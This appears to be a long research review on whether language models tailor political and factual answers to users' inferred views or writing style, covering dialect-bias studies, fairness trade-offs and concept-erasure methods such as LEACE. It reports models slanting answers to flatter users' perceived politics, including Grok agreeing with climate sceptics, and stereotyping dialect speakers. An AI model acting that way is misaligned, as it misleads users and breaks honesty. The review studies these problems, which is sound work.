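Emphasis is harder to measure than stance, because two answers can differ greatly without contradicting each other. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, studied emphasis by reading ChatGPT's answers closely. They created two users, one with typical Republican opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, and the other with typical Democratic ones. ChatGPT received these opinions either through its memory of earlier chats or through custom instructions, a settings box where users describe themselves. The researchers never named a party, and most of the eight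 questions they then asked were about other subjects.

Both users that ChatGPT remembered asked it for three ways to improve America, and it recommended better education to each. It stressed national history and shared values to the user with Republican opinions, and investment in public schools and social mobility to the user with Democratic opinions. The Republican user with custom instructions also got a recommendation to finish physical barriers on the border, which is a change of stance, even though none of the four opinions concerned immigration. ChatGPT's lists of recent scientific developments and its account of how climate change affects the world barely differed between the users.

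The study is small, and ordinary randomness could explain some of the differences. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu measured the overlap between two answers as the number of distinct words found in both, divided by the number found in either. Answers to a Republican and a Democrat whose views were stored in memory scored 0.24 on average. Answers to the same Republican scored 0.23 when one drew on memory and the other on custom instructions. By this measure, changing the user's politics made no more difference than changing the setting that stored them, so the evidence for tailoring rests on the researchers' reading of what the answers said.

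*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied real users instead of invented ones. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, an average of about 90 each. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini then explained one possible government policy on each of ten political topics, once with the student's chat history and once without it. The students used a four-point scale to rate how similar each explanation was to their own views.

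Chat history alone made no significant difference to how closely the model's explanations matched a student's views. The match depended on whether the model could infer the student's politics from that history. To test this, the researchers asked the model to describe the student's politics and had the student rate the description's accuracy. Explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views when the student rated the description very accurate than when the model couldn't infer any views. The same students rated both the descriptions and the explanations, so some of this link could come from students who rated everything generously.

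This study is the closest of the studies to everyday use. The chat histories contained the students' own writing styles, but also their subjects, opinions and personal details, and Jain and colleagues didn't separate style from the rest.

Another part of their study shows why such comparisons need care. They gave models accounts of personal conflicts in which the user had behaved badly and measured how often the replies didn't suggest that the user was at fault. Adding a summary of the student's chat history raised this rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But for Llama 4 Scout, adding unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the student raised it by 15 points. More text in the prompt can apparently make some models more agreeable, even when the text reveals nothing about the user. The political test didn't include unrelated conversations as a control.

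An answer can also mislead through emphasis even if every statement in it is true. Fu and colleagues had AI judges mark four kinds of slant: treating one position as the only defensible one, using loaded contrasts, leaving out one side's facts or arguments, and making moral judgements that went beyond the evidence. Leaving out facts is the most troublesome kind for someone asking about the minimum wage, because if they hear only about job losses, they can't tell that anything is missing. They can at least see an open recommendation.

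### Changes of fact

On questions with well-established answers, most systems gave every user the same answer. In Timoneda's audit, users ranged from strongly sceptical about climate change to strongly convinced by the evidence. Answers were scored on a scale where 10 stood for the scientific consensus, and GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral scored above 9.8 with users at both extremes. Gemma's answers also followed the consensus, but it took a position in only about half of its replies to sceptics. All six systems condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it.

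Grok was the exception on climate change. It scored 9.64 when the user revealed nothing beforehand and 6.78 when the user was a strong sceptic. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics agreed with them outright, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Its score also fell, to 8.35, for people who strongly accepted the evidence, so agreement with the user can't explain the whole drop for sceptics.

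*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports broader differences in two models' answers to politically charged factual questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent. The models gave more liberal answers to women than to men and to Hispanic users than to white users. They gave more conservative answers to older users than to younger ones and to Black users than to white users. Since Black Americans vote heavily for Democrats, the models don't seem to have guessed Black users' politics accurately and then tailored their answers to please them. Models may respond to signs that a user belongs to a group in ways that have little to do with what its members believe.

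### What would isolate grammar

These studies varied party labels, stated opinions, loaded terms, premises, demographic traits or whole chat histories. None changed only a user's grammar, punctuation or register and measured the effect on political answers. Comparing demographic groups doesn't isolate grammar either, because people in different groups may also write about different things. Research on dialect comes closer, but its best-known results are about how models judge a speaker's character.

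Translating a question is partly comparable to changing its style, because it completely changes the form but keeps most of the content. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' answers to political questions in Switzerland's national languages. The language barely affected GPT-5.4's and Claude's answers, but it changed the politics of Mistral's and Llama's. These changes didn't follow the real political divide between the country's language regions, so the models don't seem to have been matching the views of a typical speaker of each language. They may instead process some languages differently from others.

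Suppose a model starts out evenly divided about a user's party and changes its answers in proportion to its confidence. A style cue that raises the probability of "conservative" from 50 to 55 percent moves the model a tenth of the way to certainty, so it would have a tenth of the effect of a stated party. By this rough estimate, the fall of 28 to 62 points that Törnberg and Schimmel found for a stated party would shrink to about 3 to 6 points for the style cue. The real effect could be zero if models ignore weak cues, or much larger if they treat a likely guess as a fact.

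A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could write hundreds of pairs of factual and policy questions like the two about the minimum wage, check that both questions in each pair ask for the same thing, and score the answers separately for tone, emphasis, stance and fact. They could also ask the model to guess each writer's politics. If the answers differed but the guesses didn't, the model would be reacting to style without inferring a viewpoint from it.

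### How training on approval could strengthen the effect

Sycophancy plausibly comes from training on human feedback. Timoneda explains that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so an assistant trained on their preferences learns to agree.

To agree with someone who hasn't stated an opinion, the assistant has to guess it. Suppose, with invented values, that an answer slanted towards the rater's view earns one more point of approval than a neutral answer, and an answer slanted the wrong way earns one point less. If the guess is right with probability *p*, the average gain from slanting is

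*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

A guess with a 55 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and one with an 80 percent chance earns 0.6. Any cue that works better than chance, including punctuation, therefore brings some reward.

The result changes if raters dislike opposition more than they enjoy agreement. If a wrong slant loses two points, slanting raises the expected score only when *p* is above two-thirds, as in the earlier example of acting on a guess. Training would then reward slanting an answer for someone who names a party, but not for someone who leaves out capital letters. That would fit the large effects of stated ideology and the small effects of demographic traits, though it doesn't prove that raters' approval caused either. If raters recognised slanted answers and marked them down, they would remove the incentive to slant.

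None of these studies followed a model through training to see when the effect appeared. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues say that finding the cause would require comparing successive versions from the same training process, or a base model with its fine-tuned counterpart. Instructions added after training may matter too. In the personal-conflict test by Jain and colleagues, three of the five models became far more agreeable when given a summary of the user and an instruction to personalise than when given the full chat history. GPT-5.1 didn't become significantly more agreeable in either case, so the effect isn't inevitable in a model trained on human feedback.

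### Conversations between like-minded people

A sceptic might object that a model could agree with users without any tendency to flatter them. People often discuss politics with others who share their views, so in the training text a conservative remark may usually get a conservative reply. Suppose 70 percent of the replies to remarks in favour of a higher minimum wage agree with them. A base model that agreed 70 percent of the time when continuing such conversations would be well calibrated. Whether the wage should rise is partly a question of values, so the model wouldn't be contradicting a known fact to please the user.

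A researcher who asks a model the same question once with a political cue and once without could mistake randomness for sycophancy. If the model gives each of two opposing answers half the time, the two responses will differ half the time even if the cue has no effect.

Randomness can't explain the main results. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked a question four times, a model usually chose the same option each time. Random variation also wouldn't keep moving answers towards the user's side.

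The point about like-minded people explains well how a base model should continue a conversation, but advising a user is a different task. The 70 percent figure can help a novelist write realistic dialogue between two friends, because it is evidence about what the second friend would say. It doesn't help answer the casual writer's question about what a $15 minimum wage would do to employment, since how often supporters talk to each other is not evidence of how many jobs would disappear. An assistant also doesn't have to speak like a randomly chosen acquaintance of the user, because developers decide what kind of speaker it should be and can train it to give supporters and opponents the same account of the evidence.

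The objection does matter for explaining where the agreement comes from. If some of it comes from conversations in the training text, changing how raters judge answers may not remove all of it. The objection also shows that the tests are limited on questions of value, such as whether the minimum wage should rise. An experiment can show that an assistant's stance depends on the user, but not which stance, if any, it should have taken, because no survey of human conversations can establish how often it ought to agree.

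## The case for equal treatment and what it requires

The best evidence that language models treat people unfairly because of how they write comes from research on dialect, not politics. Researchers give a model two texts that mean about the same thing but are written in different dialects, and ask it to judge the writers. If the judgements differ, the wording is the likely cause.

### One tweet in two dialects

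Sociolinguists have long studied prejudice with the matched-guise method, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the method for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They used 2,019 tweets in African-American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, the researchers put each text into an unfinished sentence about what a person who says it tends to be like, and recorded the probability the model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy" as the next word.

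They also tested 2,000 tweets in each dialect that weren't translations of each other. The results were similar to those for the translated pairs, so they combined the two sets. The published averages therefore include some texts that differed in subject as well as dialect.

The adjectives tested on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 came from a series of studies, starting in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The five words that these models linked most strongly with African-American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the five words that Americans linked most strongly with African Americans in 1933 and 1951.

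When Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans by name, the models were much more positive than they were about people who wrote in African American English. The researchers rated the models' adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive) and compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had further trained on human feedback. The rating for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The rating for people who wrote in the dialect hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. The feedback apparently led the model to describe the group more favorably without changing its response to the group's dialect.

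The dialect also affected the models' decisions. When they matched writers to occupations, they linked African-American English least with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant with no bearing on guilt, such as a tweet about bad dreams, they convicted 68.7 percent of the time for African-American English and 62.1 percent for standard English. When the prompt said the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence 27.7 percent of the time for African-American English and 22.8 percent for standard English.

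Neither Appalachian English nor text with random errors evoked the same stereotypes, so a general dislike of non-standard writing can't explain the results. The researchers also tested eight features of African-American English separately, and each one evoked the stereotypes to some degree. Two of them, "ain't" and "-in" for "-ing", are also common in other people's casual writing.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the newest of the 12 models was a 2023 version of GPT-4. The larger models showed more prejudice against the dialect than the smaller ones, so Hofmann and colleagues warned that the problem might grow, a warning we can now check against later research.

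### Newer models and other dialects

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini. They used 350 Wikipedia passages in seven German dialects, each with a version in standard German. In one task, a model read both versions of a passage, wrote short profiles of the two supposed writers and recommended which one should visit a careers fair stall hiring psychiatrists and which should visit one hiring farmworkers.

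The researchers scored such decisions from −1 to 1, where 1 means every choice followed the stereotype and 0 means no overall lean. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on education, so it gave the dialect writer the less educated role about 95 percent of the time. The larger model was more biased in all 22 comparisons where two models from the same family differed significantly on these decisions.

A score of 0.91 probably overstates the effect of dialect in real recruitment. The model had to divide two options between two people who differed only in dialect, and even a slight preference can decide nearly every case when nothing else distinguishes them. A real recruiter's model would also have information about qualifications and experience.

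In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, using a scale from 1 to 5. When the models rated one tweet at a time, most of the gaps between dialects were small to moderate. When they rated both versions together, the gaps usually grew, by 52 percent on average for DeepSeek-V3. A model that ranks job applicants against each other may therefore be less fair than tests of one text at a time suggest.

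One of the largest gaps was for "articulation", at 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations when the models rated tweets separately. There was almost no gap for "determination". The prompts asked about the tweet, and "articulate" and "sophisticated" partly describe its style, so gaps on those words are easier to defend than rating a tweet as less intelligent because of its dialect.

Naming the dialect often made the bias worse in both of these studies, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that models were more positive when a prompt named African Americans. The comparison isn't exact because the later researchers named a dialect, not a race. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about race without thinking much about dialect.

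The evidence on housing is weaker. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), Abdullah and Orji gave ten open-weight models 260 statements in four kinds of English and measured the probabilities of words describing the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. African-American English and Nigerian Pidgin made negative words more likely than standard American English did. Pidgin raised the probability of negative words about a tenant by about 20 percent. Nigerian Standard English, the variety that schools and institutions use, made negative words less likely. Both Nigerian varieties suggest the same nationality, so nationality alone can't explain the difference between them.

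But the effects were small, and only modestly larger than those of a trivial change such as whether the person likes red or blue. Nigerian Pidgin also made positive words more likely, and it raised the likelihood of "loud" and "quiet" by nearly the same amount. These results look more like confusion than a stereotype, and part of the reason may be that Pidgin and African-American English were much harder for the models to predict than the other two varieties.

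Bias can also disappear from one generation of models to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models that screened job applications, looking at race and gender rather than dialect. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points, a 2024 model from OpenAI favoured Black applicants by 0.6 points, and OpenAI's 2026 model showed no significant gap. Developers have faced years of criticism about racial bias in hiring and have a well-known way to test for it, but the German results suggest that dialect hasn't had the same attention.

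### Describing a stereotype or acting on it

One could object that the models only repeat what people think. A sentence about what a certain kind of speaker "tends to be" prompts a model to repeat descriptions of such speakers from its training text. If many people consider a dialect uneducated, a model has to capture that opinion to predict text well. On Andreas's account, the prediction needn't express a belief the model holds.

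Research on Straattaal gives this objection some support. Straattaal is a Dutch youth variety that developed in multicultural cities and borrows words from Sranan (a language of Suriname), Moroccan languages and others. For *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues asked seven models to assign Straattaal and standard Dutch words to one of two names, only one of which suggested a migration background. On a scale where 1 means every word followed the expected pattern, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80. Forty Dutch people who did a shorter version of the task averaged 0.84.

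The Dutch participants probably noticed two kinds of words and sorted them by what they knew about who uses each kind. Straattaal did develop in communities with many migrants, so their answer isn't false as a generalization. A high score on such a test shows that a person or model knows the association, but it doesn't show hostility.

The models' ratings of Straattaal also depended on whose view they were asked to give. Oldenhof and colleagues had the models rate each variety from 0 to 100. When told to answer as someone who uses Straattaal, the models shifted their ratings about 56 points in its favour on average, compared with no instruction, and all seven rated it above standard Dutch. This suggests that their prejudice against Straattaal isn't fixed.

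Decision tasks are a better test of the objection. "Many people think speakers of this dialect are uneducated" can be a true description of society, but "This person should apply for the farm job" applies the stereotype to someone who may not fit it. Bui and colleagues asked models for recommendations and got stereotyped ones.

The evidence from the imaginary trials is less clear. GPT-2 is a base model, so it might have favored conviction because it was predicting what a prejudiced court would do. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the same gap in convictions, and OpenAI had trained both to answer requests, not just to continue documents.

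An applicant who loses a job because a model imitated a biased recruiter is harmed just as much as if the model believed the stereotype itself. The distinction matters more for finding a remedy. If models can take more than one view of a dialect, developers may be able to influence which view a model uses for decisions, even if the stereotype remains in the model.

Causal Map's blog post *Hofmann et al* (2024) objects to the design of Hofmann and colleagues' experiment. Most of each prompt was in standard English, so a text in African-American English also switched dialect. The model might be responding to the switch, perhaps because crime dramas often quote people that way. The post describes a hypothetical test with a Polish prompt that quotes Russian speakers and a Russian prompt that quotes Polish speakers. If the model were negative about the quoted speakers both times, it couldn't be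 favouring one nation over the other. The author didn't run this test, and Hofmann and colleagues didn't try prompts written entirely in African-American English.

The German study partly answers this objection. Its instructions were in English, so standard German and dialect passages both involved a switch of language, and the models still treated them differently. But the objection is still a good reason for caution about chatbots, because a model might respond to someone who types a question in dialect differently from the way it judges a quoted stranger.

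### Worse help for some writers

Most people use chatbots to get help. When a system works less well for some groups than for others, researchers call it a quality-of-service harm. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested for such harms with everyday shopping questions, such as what to consider when buying running shoes, and found statistically significant differences between dialects.

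*Lost in Translation* (2026) tested 34 open models using 190,911 prompts for writing tasks that kept the same intent but varied in English fluency. Less fluent prompts got worse answers. Each extra point on a four-point measure of fluency raised answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so going from the bottom of one such measure to the top would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. Spelling and grammar mistakes mattered less than vocabulary and how the request was organized.

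That gap is modest, and part of it may reflect how quality was scored. The models copied the vocabulary and rhetoric of the prompts, so if the scoring rewarded polished prose, answers to plainly worded questions would score lower even if they were just as helpful.

Tasks with a right answer avoid this problem. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), AI agents searched email and carried out office tasks for people who phrased the same request in different ways. On the email search, requests in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and Black South African English lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 3.9 percentage points. On one of the other tests, indirect requests lowered the success rate by 22 points.

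Casual writing had no significant effect on any of the three tests, while formal writing lowered success by 12 to 14 points on two of them. The casual writer who asked about the minimum wage might therefore get better service than the formal one, at least from an agent. Other evidence is also mixed. Haq and Saldías (2026) found in *Dialect vs Demographics* that two open models refused less often when a prompt used dialect than when the user stated their race.

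*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, is the largest test with real conversations, but it varied users' names instead of their writing style. The researchers replayed requests to ChatGPT with different names attached, across millions of conversations, and found no significant differences in accuracy or clarity by the gender or race that a name suggested. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1 percent of pairs of answers overall, though the rate was above 2 percent when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. These results are reassuring about names, but the researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect bias from differences in how groups write.

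### Four standards

*Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (2023) sorts definitions of fairness into four broad families and calls each one reasonable. For writing style, "equal treatment" can mean four different, specific standards.

The simplest form of equal treatment is counterfactual invariance, which means giving the same answer in substance whatever style the question is written in. It can't require the same words, since a chatbot may word its answer differently when one person asks the same question twice. Eloundou and colleagues therefore compared patterns across many answers.

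Equal quality of help is a different requirement, which allows answers to differ as long as they are equally accurate, clear and useful to the people who receive them. A model would meet this standard if it explained the research in simpler words to a reader who needed them, but might not if it gave everyone the same technical summary.

Equal error rates matter when a model sorts people into categories. Suppose a program labels writers as supporters or opponents of a higher minimum wage. Under this standard, opponents who write casually should be as likely to be mislabelled as supporters as opponents who write formally. The same should hold for supporters mislabelled as opponents.

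The last standard is calibration within groups, which came up earlier as a reason to let models use style. For a program that gives a label but no probability, the nearest equivalent is equal precision, meaning the label "supporter" is right equally often in both groups.

### Why the last two standards conflict

A model generally cannot have both equal error rates and equal precision across groups when a view is more common in one group than in another. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, showed why in a study of programs that predict reoffending.

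Suppose 60 percent of casual writers and 40 percent of formal writers support the increase. In each group, a program misses 20 percent of the supporters and is right 75 percent of the time when it labels someone a supporter.

Of 1,000 casual writers, 600 are supporters, and the program identifies 480 of them. Those 480 must make up 75 percent of everyone it labels a supporter, so it has to label 640 people as supporters. The other 160 are opponents, which means the program mislabels 40 percent of the group's 400 opponents. The same calculation for formal writers gives a much lower percentage.

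| | Casual writers | Formal writers |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters per 1,000 people | 600 | 400 |
| Supporters the program finds | 480 | 320 |
| Opponents it labels as supporters | 160 | 107 |
| All opponents | 400 | 600 |
| Share of opponents mislabelled | 40% | 18% |

In general, if *p* is the share of supporters in a group,

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

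The false-positive rate is the share of opponents that the program mislabels. If precision and the miss rate are the same in both groups, the last two parts of the formula are the same too. Only *p*/(1 − *p*) differs, at 1.5 for casual writers and 0.67 for formal ones, so the false-positive rate has to be 2.25 times as high for casual writers.

A developer who wanted to bring the casual writers' rate down to 18 percent would have to give up something else. If the miss rate stayed at 20 percent, precision for casual writers would have to rise to 87 percent. That would require a better program for them, and the label "supporter" would then be more reliable for casual writers than for formal ones. If precision stayed at 75 percent, the program would have to miss 64 percent of casual supporters. The conflict disappears only if both groups contain the same share of supporters or the program never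 mislabels an opponent. (A program that labelled nobody a supporter would also avoid it, but it would be useless.)

### When the conflict affects a chatbot

Eloundou and colleagues distinguish fairness to the person using a chatbot, which they call first-person fairness, from fairness to the people a system ranks or judges. Most research on algorithmic fairness has dealt with the second kind, such as in loans, sentencing and job applications. But people more often ask a chatbot to help write their own résumé than to screen someone else's. The researchers point out that some common measures of fairness apply only when a system makes a classification decision.

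When both writers ask what a $15 minimum wage would do to employment, the chatbot can give each an accurate account of the research without classifying either of them. Because it labels nobody a supporter, it produces no false positives, so Chouldechova's formula doesn't prevent the two answers from being equally good, and a good answer for one writer doesn't make the other's worse.

The conflict returns if the chatbot uses a guess about its user to decide what to say. Suppose it gave everyone it guessed was a supporter an answer that favoured the increase. With the figures above, 40 percent of casual opponents would get an answer slanted against their view, compared with 18 percent of formal opponents. Its developers could equalize those shares only by making the guess less reliable for one group or by failing to identify more of that group's supporters. They could also avoid the problem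 by not slanting the answer.

Some guesses about a user are harder to avoid. A chatbot that restricts what it tells children, and estimates from a user's writing whether they are a child, has to decide whether to restrict its answers to each person. If it mistakes adults who write in a certain dialect for children more often than other adults, its developers face the same choice between kinds of error. The choice also arises when someone uses a language model to screen tenants, rank job applicants or pick voters for a campaign to contact.

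Equal service for users doesn't guarantee fairness to the people they write about. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a user named Lakisha who asks for help with a reference letter for Emily. Lakisha should get good help however she writes, but the letter also affects Emily and the employer.

### One account for every political camp

A separate argument for equal treatment is political neutrality, which would matter even if every user were happy with their answer. If an assistant that much of the public relies on told supporters of a higher minimum wage mainly about pay and opponents mainly about lost jobs, each side would think it had consulted the same neutral source. They could argue about the policy without realizing they had been given different evidence.

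Partisan newspapers give their readers different accounts, but anyone can buy two papers and compare them. A chatbot's answers are private, and the user may not know that the chatbot has guessed their politics. Few people would think to ask the same question again while pretending to be someone else.

A model that treats everyone the same can still be slanted, and the slant has more influence when everyone gets the same answer. Törnberg and Schimmel found that six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans when users said nothing about themselves. If developers stopped those models from adapting to users but changed nothing else, conservatives would get the left-leaning answers too.

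An answer that included the best arguments of both sides would serve conservatives better than one adapted to their views, and it wouldn't require the model to guess who they are. One might see adaptation as a rough form of pluralism, since each camp hears its own side, but conservatives who hear only the conservative case are no better informed than they would be by a left-leaning answer.

OpenAI's rules don't let a model assume that a user wants a political slant, and Anthropic says Claude should treat opposing views with equal depth. Neither of these public commitments mentions writing style.

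In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful on factual questions and meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". Under that standard, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The order doesn't govern what companies offer to the public. It mainly addresses the developer's slant rather than adaptation to the user, and it leaves unclear whether a user whose writing style only suggests conservative views has "prompted" a conservative answer.

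A neutral model can treat some claims as more likely than others. Most of the systems in Timoneda's audit gave the same account of the scientific consensus to climate sceptics and to people convinced by the evidence. Under the neutrality argument, models should do this on factual questions, even though one side will like the answer less. Whether the minimum wage should rise depends partly on values, so a neutral answer would have to explain what each side cares about and leave the choice to the user.

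### When the same words help one reader more

Identical answers can still help some readers more than others. Suppose a chatbot tells both writers who asked about the minimum wage that "estimated employment elasticities are small but heterogeneous". A writer who has studied economics learns that most estimates of job losses are small but that they vary. One who hasn't may learn nothing.

Eloundou and colleagues note a simple case for ignoring what a name suggests about a person's background, because names are an unreliable guide to it. They also note a case for adapting to a user's likely background in some contexts, if this makes answers more useful on average. Both points apply to writing style. A casual style is weak evidence that someone doesn't know economics, since many economists type in lower case.

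Still, the objection shows that a strict rule of identical wording would be a mistake. Such a rule favours the readers the standard answer suits best, who are likely to write like the educated people who wrote much of the training text. Equal quality of help is a better standard. To apply it, researchers would have to check what people with different writing styles understand after reading an answer, not just compare the texts.

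The objection is a much weaker argument for political tailoring. Someone who doesn't know the word "elasticity" needs a plainer explanation of the same finding, and a model can offer one to everybody or ask how much detail the person wants. Guessing that someone leans left doesn't justify leaving out the evidence on job losses. If anything, a reader who has mostly heard one side's case will learn more from the other side's evidence.

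## How the link can be removed and what removal leaves behind

A developer who wants both writers in the minimum-wage example to get equally good answers can change the text a model learns from, the numbers inside the model or the answers it gives. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

### Balancing the training text

The simplest method is filtering. Suppose the training text includes 1,000 casual and 1,000 formal texts about the minimum wage, and 600 of the casual texts but 400 of the formal ones favour an increase. The developer can discard 200 casual texts that favour it and 200 formal texts that oppose it. Each style then has 400 texts on each side, so style no longer predicts opinion in the text used to train the model.

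This wastes a fifth of the text, and the developer has to know the opinion in every document. It also breaks the link only for the features that the developer balanced. If the developer defined "casual" as "without capital letters", a link between missing apostrophes and opinion could survive. Balancing every combination of ten yes-or-no features would involve 1,024 groups of texts, many of them tiny.

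Counterfactual augmentation adds text instead of discarding it. The developer keeps every original and adds a version in the other style, casual or formal, with the same meaning. There are now 2,000 casual texts, and 600 + 400 = 1,000 of them favour the increase. The formal texts are also evenly split. This removes the link for every feature that the restyling changes.

The restyling is the weak point because language models usually do it. When Sourati and colleagues had models polish political texts, much of the evidence of party affiliation remained. A paraphrasing model can also add traits, as the experiment with hidden preferences for dolphins and eagles showed. And a model trained on the restyled texts might learn to distinguish machine-made casual writing from casual writing by people, and still link style to viewpoint when reading the latter. To detect that, a developer would have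 to test it on texts by people who write in both styles, not on more output from the same rewriting program.

A model trained from the start on perfectly balanced text would not learn to infer viewpoint from style, and its own opinions would not shift with style. However, it would be less well calibrated within each style group.

In a more modest attempt, Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of tweets in African-American and standard English. For each of their 12 traits, they trained the model to give both versions the score it had originally given the standard one. They chose the standard version's scores because those were less negative, not because they considered standard English the norm.

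When the fine-tuned model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between the dialects shrank for six traits and grew for the other six. When it rated both versions together, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The paper's introduction lists intelligence among the traits that improved, but its results list it among those that got worse, so the totals are more reliable than the results for single traits.

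The training examples contained only single ratings, which may explain why the gains didn't carry over to side-by-side comparisons. A model can learn to give two tweets the same rating but still associate dialect with stupidity, and that association can reappear when it compares the tweets directly. At best, the training made some single ratings independent of style. The main results don't show whether it weakened the model's other abilities. Instructing the model to be fair reduced the side-by-side bias and sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but its success depended on the wording.

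A developer can also remove the unwanted feature from the text before the model processes it. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) did this for logic puzzles by having GPT-4o-mini replace events such as "husbands set the alarm" with randomly chosen letters, so that a model couldn't rely on what it had learned about husbands and alarms. After fine-tuning on only 100 such examples, models with three billion parameters beat both larger models and models given ordinary fine-tuning on two reasoning tests.

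The equivalent for style would be a program that rewrites every question in one plain style before passing it to the answering model. That model would then have less evidence about the writer, though the rewriting program would still have all of it. The comparison with logic puzzles is also imperfect, because a letter can replace an event without changing the logic, whereas no neutral style can express every sentence without some loss.

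### Erasing a viewpoint from the model's internals

Inside a language model, text becomes long lists of numbers called representations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict an attribute, such as the writer's politics, from those numbers. Concept erasure changes the numbers so that probes can no longer predict that attribute.

Adversarial training does this with a contest between two networks. One, the adversary, learns to predict the writer's view from the main model's representations. The main model learns to do its own task while making the adversary fail, by minimising

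task loss − λ × adversary's loss

where λ sets how much the erasure matters compared with the task. If the adversary ends up guessing at random, the viewpoint seems to be gone, but a different adversary might still find it. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) show that suitable classifiers could still partly recover attributes after several earlier kinds of erasure, including an adversarial one. They also note that adversarial models can be hard to train.

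Linear concept erasure offers a guarantee against a whole class of probes. A linear classifier multiplies each number in a representation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method, also called LEACE, after which no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, meaning one that gives everybody the same probability. The guarantee covers log loss and every other convex penalty. The paper proves that it holds exactly when the groups have the same average representation:

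E[*X* | supporter] = E[*X* | opponent]

Here *X* is the list of numbers that represents a text, and E means the average. To meet the condition, LEACE first rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction. It then removes the direction in which the two groups' averages differ and reverses the rescaling. The paper shows that no other linear edit meets the condition with a smaller average change to the representations.

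Two groups can have the same average and still differ. Suppose one of the numbers is 0 for every opponent of the increase and either +1 or −1, with equal probability, for every supporter. Both groups average 0. A linear classifier must treat a higher number as steadily stronger evidence for one side, so its best prediction under log loss is a 50 percent chance that each person is a supporter. A classifier that ignores the sign can sort everyone correctly. Language models have many non-linear steps, so they might use information that a linear probe can't find.

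The *LEACE* paper conjectures that blocking every non-linear classifier without damaging the representations requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described the problem as largely open. Akbari and colleagues have since trained a series of networks to reduce a general measure of statistical dependence, and report better protection than earlier methods for the same loss of usefulness. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a non-linear method with a guarantee, but the guarantee depends on conditions on the whole population, and a developer has only a sample.

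### What erasure costs

Erasing a concept can have little effect on performance in a narrow task. The *LEACE* experiments erased gender from representations of short biographies, then used them to predict each person's profession. The gender gap below measures how much the classifier's success at identifying professions differed between men and women.

| Representations and classifier | Accuracy | Gender gap |
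|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After erasure | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After erasure, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier for accuracy brought back about two-thirds of the gap that erasure had removed, even though a linear classifier could no longer predict gender from the representations. A developer who erases an attribute therefore can't assume that the next person to train on those representations will get a fair result.

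Erasure can do far more harm to text prediction. In a second experiment, the researchers removed linear information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of several language models. The prediction loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, and that of LLaMA 30B from 0.62 to 1.96. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions did not change either model's loss. For comparison, a predictor that used only word frequencies would have a loss of 2.90.

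Parts of speech matter much more to prediction than a writer's politics, so erasing viewpoint should harm prediction far less than erasing parts of speech. But grammar is a large part of style, so the experiment is a strong reason not to break the link by erasing style instead.

Erasing viewpoint has a different problem, because LEACE removes information regardless of its source. If a user says "I'm a committed Democrat" and asks for the party's best argument, the model might lose that stated affiliation along with its guesses about other users' politics.

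### When the erased attribute is correlated with something useful

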